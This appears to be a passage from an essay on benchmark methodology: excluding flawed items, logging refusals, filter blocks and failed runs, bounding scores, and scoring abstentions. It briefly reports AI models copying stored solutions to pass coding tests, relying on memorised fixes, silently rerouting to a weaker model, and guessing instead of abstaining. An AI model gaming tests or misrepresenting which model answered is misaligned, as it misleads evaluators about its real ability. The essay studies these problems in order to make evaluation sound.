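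Some of these rejections are still debatable. In one task, the developers switched to a different way of passing a database password to another program, and 25 patches failed a new test because they couldn't handle a password stored as a number. Whether those patches are wrong or the test is too strict depends on how much a competent developer should infer from the issue.

The faults that auditors find also depend on how they select tasks. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, in which lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, the tests required an operator meaning "is not one of" to behave like its opposite, so only a wrong solution could pass. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark started from suspicious tasks. In that audit, engineers named insufficient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks,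 and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

DatBench is an example of one-sided screening. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI team (2026) built it from 33 existing datasets that test how well models understand images. To find bad labels, the team took the questions that all 27 of its models got wrong and gave them to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, along with the official answers. They discarded every question that GPT-5.2 flagged as ambiguous, mislabeled or impossible to answer at the image's resolution. This removed 42% of the spatial reasoning questions.

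Each of those removals raises the score of every model in the study. Removing 42% of the questions lifts a model's score from 40% to 69% (0.40 / 0.58) without changing any of its answers. The screen also fails to catch most wrong labels that a model can match by accident. If each of the 27 models independently had a 5% chance of giving the wrong "official" answer, none would give it on about a quarter of such questions (0.95²⁷), and the other three quarters would stay in the test.

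Looking first at questions that every model fails is a sensible way to find faults with little effort. The DatologyAI team accept that their strict policy may sacrifice some valid hard questions, and they reserve up to a fifth of the smaller version of DatBench for hard questions that GPT-5.2 confirmed as sound. A separate filter lowers scores by removing questions that models can answer without seeing the image. But the higher scores in spatial reasoning do not show that the models are better at it than the old test suggested.

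### When broken items hold strong systems back

OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench because its faults made models look less capable than they were. The company uses the benchmark to help judge how dangerous a model's autonomy might be, and for that purpose underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it.

Impossible items lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones. If a share b of the items is impossible and a system solves a share s of the sound ones, it scores (1 − b) × s, which is b × s too low. With b at 10%, a system that solves 20% of the sound items loses 2 points, while one that solves 95% loses 9.5. Impossible items account for about 12% of the first system's failures and 69% of the second's. Most of the stronger system's failures therefore don't reflect its ability, and leaving the broken items in makes further progress harder to measure.

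This effect dominates when wrongly rejected answers outnumber wrongly accepted ones. Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many answers SWE-bench Verified wrongly rejected by having an AI model loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict, then regrading 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Counting them as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission, with a median of 45, or 9 points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit because loosening any test lets some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Wang and colleagues attribute 6 points to weak tests, and Yu and colleagues attribute 11 to 15, so a median gain of at most 9 points is not enough to show that Verified understated the performance of the leading systems of 2025.

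It also matters whether the system has already seen the answers. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed were impossible, no system could score above 83.6% on Verified. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on Vals AI's leaderboard, 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those tasks were probably solvable by a model that follows a project's conventions closely enough to guess what the tests require. Another explanation is memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter from a later release of the software that was not specified in the issue. A broken item can be easy for a model that has memorized the fix, so leaving it in no longer makes the score a conservative estimate.

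### Tasks that would not run

Evaluators also drop tasks that do not run on their computers, for instance because the tests need internet access or old software versions conflict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489. Anthropic, which makes Claude, later fixed the problems and used all 500.

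OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* handles this well. It reports that the model solved 54.6% of the tasks, names the 23 it omitted, and adds that the score would be 52.1% if those counted as failures. By the same arithmetic, the score would be 56.7% if the model had solved all 23, so the omission changed the score by at most 2.5 points.

Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks could change a model's score by at most 3.2 points. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because at least one system had solved 11 of the 16, so they were not unusually hard. Epoch AI calculated that the omission would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Changes this small hardly matter when one model leads another by 20 points, but they could matter among the top three on Vals AI's leaderboard, which are within 0.8 points of one another. Omissions are least harmful if the evaluator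 decides which tasks to leave out before the run and leaves out the same ones for every system. Tasks that start and then crash or run out of time are different, since the system may have caused the failure.

### A procedure for removing items

1. Write the exclusion rules before any system's results are available. Aggarwal and Hu's question is a good model for coding tasks: would every correct fix pass, if competent developers wrote it from the description without seeing the tests? "No system solves it" should not be on the list of reasons. The rules also need to say how many reviewers must agree. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound items and catches 70% of broken ones, independently of the others, removing an item on a single vote out of three discards 27% of the sound items and 97% of the broken ones. Requiring two votes discards 3% and 78%.

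2. Hide the results from the reviewers, and mix passes into what they review. A reviewer who knows that every item in the pile is a failure is not blind, even without seeing the answers. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at any model's attempt. That order is worth copying, because attempts are useful evidence later on, for instance when one contains a valid solution that nobody had thought of.

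3. Check a random sample of passes if there are too many to check in full. With 400 passes, an auditor might examine 80 and find 8 wrong, which suggests about 40 wrong passes in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 74. The auditor should also read how the system reached its answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history.

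4. Repair an item where possible, regrade every system's answer to it, and remove it only if no repair works. A repaired test should still reject the original faulty code and accept the reference solution. It also needs a check against known wrong answers, since it is easy to loosen a test too far.

5. Log every removal with the item's identifier, the fault, the evidence, the reviewers' votes, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Sometimes results do reveal faults that no one had foreseen. The makers of *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, excluded 35 of 237 tasks after evaluation, in an audit that drew on 5,688 stored attempts by the models. They released the attempts and their audit tools, which gives outsiders a way to check the selection.

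6. Publish the score with and without the removed items, with the number of items in each and, if difficulty labels exist, the results by difficulty. If the two scores are close, readers need not worry about the exclusions. If they are as far apart as 16% and 33.2%, readers need the log to decide which is nearer to the tasks they care about.

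## Recording every case that yields no answer

When a call to a model fails during an evaluation, the test software often substitutes a default value, which can look like an answer. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain. If a call failed, the simulation ordered nothing for that company and logged a rule violation. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and in 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. Without a separate count of failed calls, these failures would have looked like bad decisions by the models.

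Luna's calls failed because they hit an account limit of 20 requests a minute, and the failures stopped once the test software kept to that limit. It is fair to rerun those calls, since the test setup caused the failures. Seven of DeepSeek's calls still failed in the second round. In each, the model used all 12,000 of its output tokens on hidden reasoning and produced no visible text. DeepSeek's users could run into the same failure, since it came from the model.

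### The kinds of non-answer

An evaluator can usually tell the kinds of missing answer apart if the logs include the raw output, any error message, the number of tokens used, and the start and end times.

| Kind | What the log shows | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | A complete reply in which the system says it is unsure | The system's behaviour, so no rerun |
| Refusal by the model | A complete reply that declines on grounds of policy or safety | The system's behaviour, so no rerun |
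| Block by the provider's filter | A notice in place of a reply, often naming a policy category | The service's behaviour, so no rerun; count separately from the model's own refusals |
| Connection failure | A network, server or rate-limit error, often many at once | Rerun, up to a fixed number of attempts |
| Timeout | The run stops at the time limit, perhaps with work half done | The system's behaviour; grade whatever it left |
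| Cut off at the length limit | Token use equals the cap; the text breaks off or is empty | The system's behaviour at that cap; report the cap |
| Unreadable format | A complete reply from which the grader cannot extract an answer | The system's behaviour, once someone has checked the grader |

An evaluator can't always tell whether a model or a filter stopped a request. A post on exe.dev's blog reproduces a notice that appeared while a Claude model was building a prototype benchmark. According to the notice, the model had declined to continue, but the request had also triggered restrictions on "violative cyber content" and been blocked under the provider's usage policy. The notice also said a retry would probably fail, so repeated retries would cost money and might yield answers for only a few unrepresentative cases.

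Sometimes a different model answers in place of the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers found that Claude Fable 5 refused some prompts or routed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Rerouting leaves no gap in the results table, so the log needs to record which model produced each reply. Someone measuring Fable 5's ability should treat the rerouted cases as non-answers, even though a customer of the service still gets an answer from the weaker model.

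An agent (a model that works through a task with tools) can also give a correct reply to a broken test. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the service that interpreted camera images went offline during a run. The agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked this as a failure. The tool's connection error revealed the problem, which the reply's format would not have done.

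### What to rerun

A rerun is justified if the cause of the missing answer is external to the system and unrelated to what the system was doing. Timeouts usually don't meet this condition. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, grades whatever work an agent had done when it timed out, and 11.8% of those runs pass. The weakest agents time out more often than they finish with a wrong answer, so dropping timeouts would help them most. Suppose a strong agent passes 70% of its runs, fails 20% and times out on 10%, while a weak one passes 20%, fails 20% and times out on 60%. Dropping the timeouts raises their scores to 78% and 50%, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 28.

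A large evaluation can need many reruns. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, eight agents each attempted 32 tasks three times, and the evaluators made 1,182 runs to get the 768 they scored. Of the rest, 215 ended because calls to the models' providers failed, and 108 were cancelled for infrastructure reasons. Another 65 were valid but surplus, and the evaluators chose which three to count by completion time and status, not by score. Runs that exceeded the time or memory limit counted as the agent's failures.

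Even random connection failures can remove hard cases more often than easy ones when hard cases need more calls to the model. If each call has a 0.1% chance of failing and one failure ends the run, a task that takes 10 calls is lost 1% of the time, and one that takes 200 calls is lost 18% of the time. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences language models' behaviour, lists this among the patterns that could bias its results. About 6% of its runs had failed, and the error messages showed that over 95% of these failures came from outside infrastructure, such as fetching an access key. The failures also came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers concluded that most of the failed runs had ended before the model produced anything, so the outcome could not have influenced which runs went missing. Other evaluators can repeat this check with little effort.

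Some runs will still have no result after the permitted retries. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from its averages but counts timeouts as failures. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of medical agents, scores all 240 of its invalid runs as zero and reports the number in each of its four conditions (63, 55, 58 and 64). With about 2,700 runs in each condition, the largest difference between those counts amounts to only a third of a point, so the zeros hardly affect the comparison.

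As with rules for removing items, the evaluator needs to set these rules before seeing any results. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and an outage in a minor tool leaves 30 passes and 70 failures. Rerunning only the failures adds about 35 passes, for a score of 65%. Rerunning all 100 gives the correct score of about 50%. The makers of the robot agents wrote their rule only after their first run had counted 30 connection errors as failures. But the rule they adopted after the vision outage treats every episode with such an error as inconclusive, "whatever its outcome", which prevents the bias that comes from rerunning only failures.

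### How infrastructure moves coding scores

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of runs, and the score rose by 6 points.

Most of that gain did not come from preventing crashes. When the engineers raised the limit to three times the recommendation, errors fell to 2.1% but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding the crashes would therefore have been a mistake. If a system passes 50% of all runs and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises its score to 53.1%.

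When the memory limit was raised from three times the recommendation to no limit at all, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, because the model could use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A run can therefore fail for lack of memory because of the model's choice, the evaluator's limit or both, and a score means little unless the evaluator publishes the limit with it.

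The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is picked. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation, but it does not remove the effect of a memory limit that applies to every run. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

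### When a filter blocks the test

In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models the same 600 logic puzzles. Some state the question, some set out the puzzle's logic in formal notation, and some present only a bundle of old letters and receipts, so the model has to work out the question. The main table ranks models by how well they recover the hidden facts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and wrong facts. A model that gives no answer to a puzzle scores 0 on it.

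A content filter blocked 585 of the 600 puzzles for Claude Fable 5.1, and one more failed because of a connection error. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the remaining 14, but its score across all 600 is 0.023, the lowest of the 25 models. Claude Fable 5 answered 393 puzzles and ranks 23rd with a score of 0.625. Dividing that score by its 65.5% coverage gives about 0.95 on the puzzles it answered. Among models that answered more than 14 puzzles, only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored higher on this measure.

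Neither figure alone measures how good Claude Fable 5 is at these puzzles. The 0.625 includes zeros for the 206 puzzles that the filter blocked, though it is the right figure for someone who wants to use the service for such puzzles as it stands. The 0.95 would be a fair estimate for all 600 if the filter had blocked puzzles at random, but blocking varied with how the puzzle was presented. Claude Opus 5 yielded no answer to any of the 120 puzzles in formal notation, whereas the filter blocked 56 of the other 480. Presentation also affects difficulty, since stating the question raised most models' rate of complete solutions by 9 to 37 points. The puzzles a model answered can therefore be easier or harder, as a group, than the full set.

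GPT-6 Astra lost 50 puzzles to connection failures, which Eisner notes spiked at the hardest of the six levels. At that level, its success rate on puzzles with no stated question fell from a high of 0.98 to 0.57. Some of that drop may be due to lost connections rather than unsolved puzzles, and rerunning the 50 puzzles would show how much.

Eisner published the individual results, so anyone can compare two models on the puzzles that both answered. Scoring GPT-6 Sol on only the 393 puzzles that Claude Fable 5 answered would remove the difference in puzzle mix, but the result would apply only to puzzles that the filter doesn't block.

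### Best-case and worst-case bounds

Counting all the missing cases as wrong, and then all of them as right, gives the lowest and highest scores they allow. Horowitz and Manski (1995) used such bounds for surveys in which some people do not respond, and Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, sets out the general method. For a test with right and wrong answers, it comes to

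lowest score = correct answers / all cases

highest score = (correct answers + non-answers) / all cases

Suppose a system answers 500 of the 600 items on a test and gets 400 right. Its accuracy when answering is 80%. Its score on all 600 is at least 400/600, or 66.7%, and at most 500/600, or 83.3%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of non-answers. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, infrastructure failures removed about 27% of runs. An agent that passed half of the remaining runs could have a true pass rate anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%.

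If two systems' bounds overlap, the evaluator cannot rank them without further assumptions. A second system that answers all 600 items and gets 450 right scores 75%, which could be above or below the first system's score. A third that answers 590 and gets 510 right scores at least 85%, so it is ahead of the first whatever happened to the missing items.

The method also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as Eisner's. The table gives the bounds for seven of the models, calculated from their published scores and coverage.

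| Model | Puzzles answered | Score on answered puzzles | Lowest score on all 600 | Highest score on all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 600 | 0.97 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 591 | 0.93 | 0.919 | 0.934 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0.99 | 0.906 | 0.989 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 445 | 0.90 | 0.669 | 0.927 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.81 | 0.573 | 0.866 |
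| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 1.000 |

GPT-6 Sol is better on these puzzles than Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, even if all their missing answers would have been perfect. It can't be ranked against Claude Fable 5, which might be slightly better or much worse. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 are consistent with almost any level of performance.

Assumptions can narrow the bounds. In the 600-item example, if the missing items are no easier than the answered ones, the highest possible score falls from 83.3% to 80%. If instead we assume only that 40 of the 100 non-answers are timeouts, which count as failures, it falls to 76.7%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Reporting a single score of 80% requires the strong assumption that the missing items resemble the answered ones. The bounds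 also don't include the uncertainty from which 600 items happened to be in the test.

Refusals can change a ranking even when they affect only a small part of a test. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) tests how well image generators render requested text, measured by how much of it is legible. Ideogram 4 refused 61 of 960 requests, all of them among the 160 with short English texts. It scores 44.9% on short English texts if refusals count as zero and 72.4% if they are excluded. Excluding them also raises its average over the test's six groups of texts from 63.5% to 68.1%, which moves it past Qwen Image 2512, at 64.9%.

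Ideogram 4's average lies between 63.5% and 69.8%, and the bounds alone don't establish which generator renders text better. The two would have tied if Ideogram 4 had rendered 23% of the text in the refused images. It scored 72.4% on the short English texts it accepted, so it is probably the better of the two on this measure. A customer who needs short English texts would still face refusals in 38% of requests like these.

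### How biometric testing counts failures

Face and fingerprint recognition have long had the same problem, since a scanner can't get a usable image from everyone. A person enrols by giving a reference image, and the system compares later images with it. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), requires testers to record every attempt and allows them to exclude data only for causes fixed in advance and independent of the comparison scores. Some vendors' software stores only the attempts that produced a match, so testers have to record the failed matches by hand.

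The standard gives a formula that combines three ways in which a system can turn away a legitimate user. Let e be the share of people who cannot enrol, a the share of later attempts that yield no usable image, and m the share of completed comparisons that wrongly find no match. For a system that allows one attempt,

share wrongly rejected = e + (1 − e)a + (1 − e)(1 − a)m

With e at 2%, a at 3% and m at 1%, the system fails 5.9% of the time, almost six times its comparison error rate, m. A vendor can lower m by accepting only very clear images, but this raises e and a. Comparing systems on m alone would therefore favour the one that rejects the most images.

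NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) evaluates software that searches a database for a face, and it counts a search as a miss if the software crashes, finds no face in the photograph or rejects the photograph as too poor, just as if the software had overlooked the right person. NIST also prints the number of fingerprint records that failed to process beside the total, even when that number is zero.

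Failures to process a photograph also lower the false-alarm rate, because software can't match a photograph to the wrong person if it can't process it. NIST counts these failures as non-matches, which it considers correct for uses such as door access, where people want the system to recognize them. It does not apply this rule to visa fraud, because an applicant with something to hide may submit a bad photograph on purpose. In visa checks, officials should investigate a failure as though the system had raised an alarm.

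## Scoring abstentions

Once the log separates abstentions from crashes, refusals and provider blocks, the evaluator has to decide how to score an abstention. The two simplest choices both distort the result. If the evaluator leaves abstentions out of the count, a system can raise its score by declining hard questions, as in the earlier example of two equally able copies. If abstentions count as wrong answers, a system scores higher by guessing when it is unsure. Guessing on 20 four-option questions adds five correct answers on average, and the 15 wrong ones don't lower the score because abstaining would also have scored zero. In real use, the same habit gives people three wrong answers for every correct guess.

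### What each measure counts

Suppose a system gets C cases right and W wrong and abstains on the other A, out of N in total. In these terms, the measures used so far are

coverage = (C + W) / N

all-item accuracy = C / N

accuracy when answering = C / (C + W)

Two further measures are

net score = (C − W) / N

threshold score = (C + t × A) / N

One scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention, where the evaluator chooses t between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, and abstaining scores t, so the system should answer only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, it should answer only when its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

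Exams usually work the other way round and take points off for errors. If an error costs L points and an abstention scores 0, an answer earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The two rules therefore have the same cut-off when t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t). They also rank systems identically, because replacing A with N − C − W gives

threshold score = t + (1 − t) × (C − L × W) / N

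Giving 0.75 points for an abstention is equivalent to taking off 3 points for an error, and giving 0.9 is equivalent to taking off 9. All-item accuracy takes off nothing for an error (L = 0). The net score takes off 1 point (L = 1), which is equivalent to giving 0.5 points for an abstention (t = 0.5). On a four-option exam, a blind guess scores zero on average if an error takes off 1/3 of a point (L = 1/3).

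Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule on a scale where never answering scores zero. On that scale,

threshold score − t = coverage × (accuracy when answering − t)

so a system does better than one that never answers only if its accuracy when answering exceeds t.

### Two models that swap places

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The measures for both models in the table are calculated from these percentages. The table also includes a system that never answers.

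| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| All-item accuracy | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Accuracy when answering | 46% | 24% | undefined |
| Net score | −4% | −51% | 0% |
| Threshold score, t = 0.5 | 48% | 24.5% | 50% |
| Threshold score, t = 0.75 | 61% | 24.8% | 75% |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −56% | −201% | 0% |

o4-mini leads by two points on all-item accuracy but is far behind on measures that distinguish errors from abstentions. GPT-5-thinking-mini takes the lead once the penalty for each error exceeds 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04. It is therefore the better choice on questions like these for anyone who considers a wrong answer even slightly worse than an abstention.

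When an error subtracts a full point, a system that never answers scores higher than both models, because even the more careful model gets more than half of its answers wrong. A person who loses as much from a false answer as they gain from a true one would therefore be better off not asking either model, unless they can check the answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of grading is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Another reason is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The model can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the paper's theory predicts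 that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge that training by tests in which admitting ignorance scores zero.

They prove that guessing is optimal under such tests by comparing average scores. An abstention always scores zero. If some answer would pass and there are finitely many plausible answers, at least one of them has a nonzero chance of passing, so giving it scores more than zero on average. This holds however unsure the model is. A model that guesses a random date for someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than a model that abstains. The proof assumes that some answer can pass; if none can, a guess also scores zero.

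Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature in influential leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer. AI graders rate its chat replies from 1 to 10, and are told to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. Some tests do reward abstention, such as a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many of the questions, but they rarely appear in the most prominent results tables.

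Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown directly that changing the scores would change how models behave. They assume that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, and it would explain why adding another hallucination test has not solved the problem. But it does not establish how much of the guessing comes from grading and how much from the first stage of training.

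### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding the scoring rule to each question, including the penalty for an error. They call this an open rubric. They tested it by asking whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a simple technique for reducing false answers. In this technique, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

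Four models were tested on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with rules that offered different rewards for abstaining. Each cell in the table shows the score without a rule, then the score with one.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43% → 52% | 71% → 73% | 46% → 55% |
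| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5% → 28% | 50% → 51% | 18% → 30% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2% → 21% | 49% → 51% | 22% → 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7% → 14% | 46% → 47% | 14% → 17% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the technique cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% (accuracy minus net score gives the errors). But accuracy also fell by 10 points (first column), so a developer who judged the technique by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the technique improved every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

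Much of that change comes from the penalty rather than from stating it. The second column applies an undisclosed one-point penalty, and the technique already helps all four models there. Stating the rule helps in another way, by removing differences in how readily models guess. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4. When told never to abstain, it was 4 points behind GPT-5 and 3 behind Grok 4, so most of the original gap came from its abstentions. The same thing happened in a separate run, where the older o4-mini led GPT-5-mini by 20.6% to 16.0% when the questions stated no rule, but trailed by 20.2% to 21.8% when both had to answer.

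The third column is weaker evidence for the technique itself. The model couldn't abstain at that setting, so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead. A small gain from choosing between two attempts is unsurprising.

Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which means they answered too often given those penalties. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test without a stated threshold is therefore closer to ordinary use, though less fair to a cautious model.

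### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric only works as intended if the model compares its own chance of being right with the threshold stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the four models above. The main results cover four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions. On a set of 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the 12 versions abstained.

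| Prompt | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line changed abstention a lot, while the threshold had little effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but without the added line the models abstained slightly less. Someone who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% could easily have concluded that the models were following the rule.

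A model that gives every one of its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct should abstain at all three thresholds, so the flat second row doesn't by itself prove disobedience. Moon notes that the results with the added line largely fit this low-confidence explanation. The decisions on individual questions are better evidence. If a model's confidence in its answer stays the same, it shouldn't decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the added line, the models made this kind of reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the threshold itself might change how confident the model is.

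Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to judge their own accuracy. The prompt showed the model a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better here (0.46 and 0.31), but raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate on real questions by only about three points.

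These results don't refute the proposal for the strongest models. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. But even a large model may follow the stated threshold loosely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the stated threshold was 10%. An evaluator who uses a stated rule should therefore run the same questions at two or more thresholds and check that coverage falls as t rises, and that the model doesn't answer questions it declined at a lower threshold. Passing both checks is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model abstains on the right questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It chose to attempt 82.4% of them, close to the 81.8% it could solve,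 but 21% of its individual decisions were wrong.

If a model ignores the threshold, a developer can apply it from outside. The model always answers, a separate step estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the software withholds the answer if that probability is below t. Moon did this by asking each model whether its own answer was true and then correcting the reply with labelled examples. Coverage fell as it should, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon made the correction on one question set and applied it to another with more obscure questions, the system answered too often and, at t = 0.75, scored worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had a similar problem with a separately trained selector for a 14-billion-parameter model. On trivia questions like those it was trained on, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%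 and cut errors among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, it still scored worse than never answering. A confidence threshold tuned on test data is therefore as vulnerable to distribution shift as an accuracy figure.

### When a low hallucination rate is no recommendation

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its main result is a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, but any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right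 raises the expected net score. A model that follows the prompt by answering only when it is at least 90% sure therefore loses points, on average, by withholding answers that are 50% to 90% likely to be right.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of errors divided by all responses that are not correct:

hallucination rate = W / (W + abstentions + partly correct answers)

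This figure is meant to measure how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the true one. That is sensible to measure, but many readers will mistake it for the share of answers that are false, which can be very different. Both error shares in the table are calculated from published figures, and the last column excludes partly correct answers. The first three rows come from the 2025 version of the test and the last from the current one.

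| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but more than half of its answers were wrong, a share similar to GPT-5's. It makes fewer errors in total because it answers far fewer questions.

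Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. (The label "Default Fallback" on its entry suggests that another model may have answered some of the questions.) The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so Claude Fable 5.2 got 12% wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, including abstentions. Its rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57% (51% to 63% given the rounding). LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third by hallucination rate, at 8%. If it knew the answers to 5% of the questions, that rate would mean that it got 7.6% of all questions wrong, and 60% of its answers would be false.

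A model's rate can even rise when it learns more. A model that gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40 has a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If its successor turns 30 of those abstentions into correct answers and makes the same 10 errors, the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although the successor is no less truthful. The rate is useful only for comparing models with similar accuracy, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the table.

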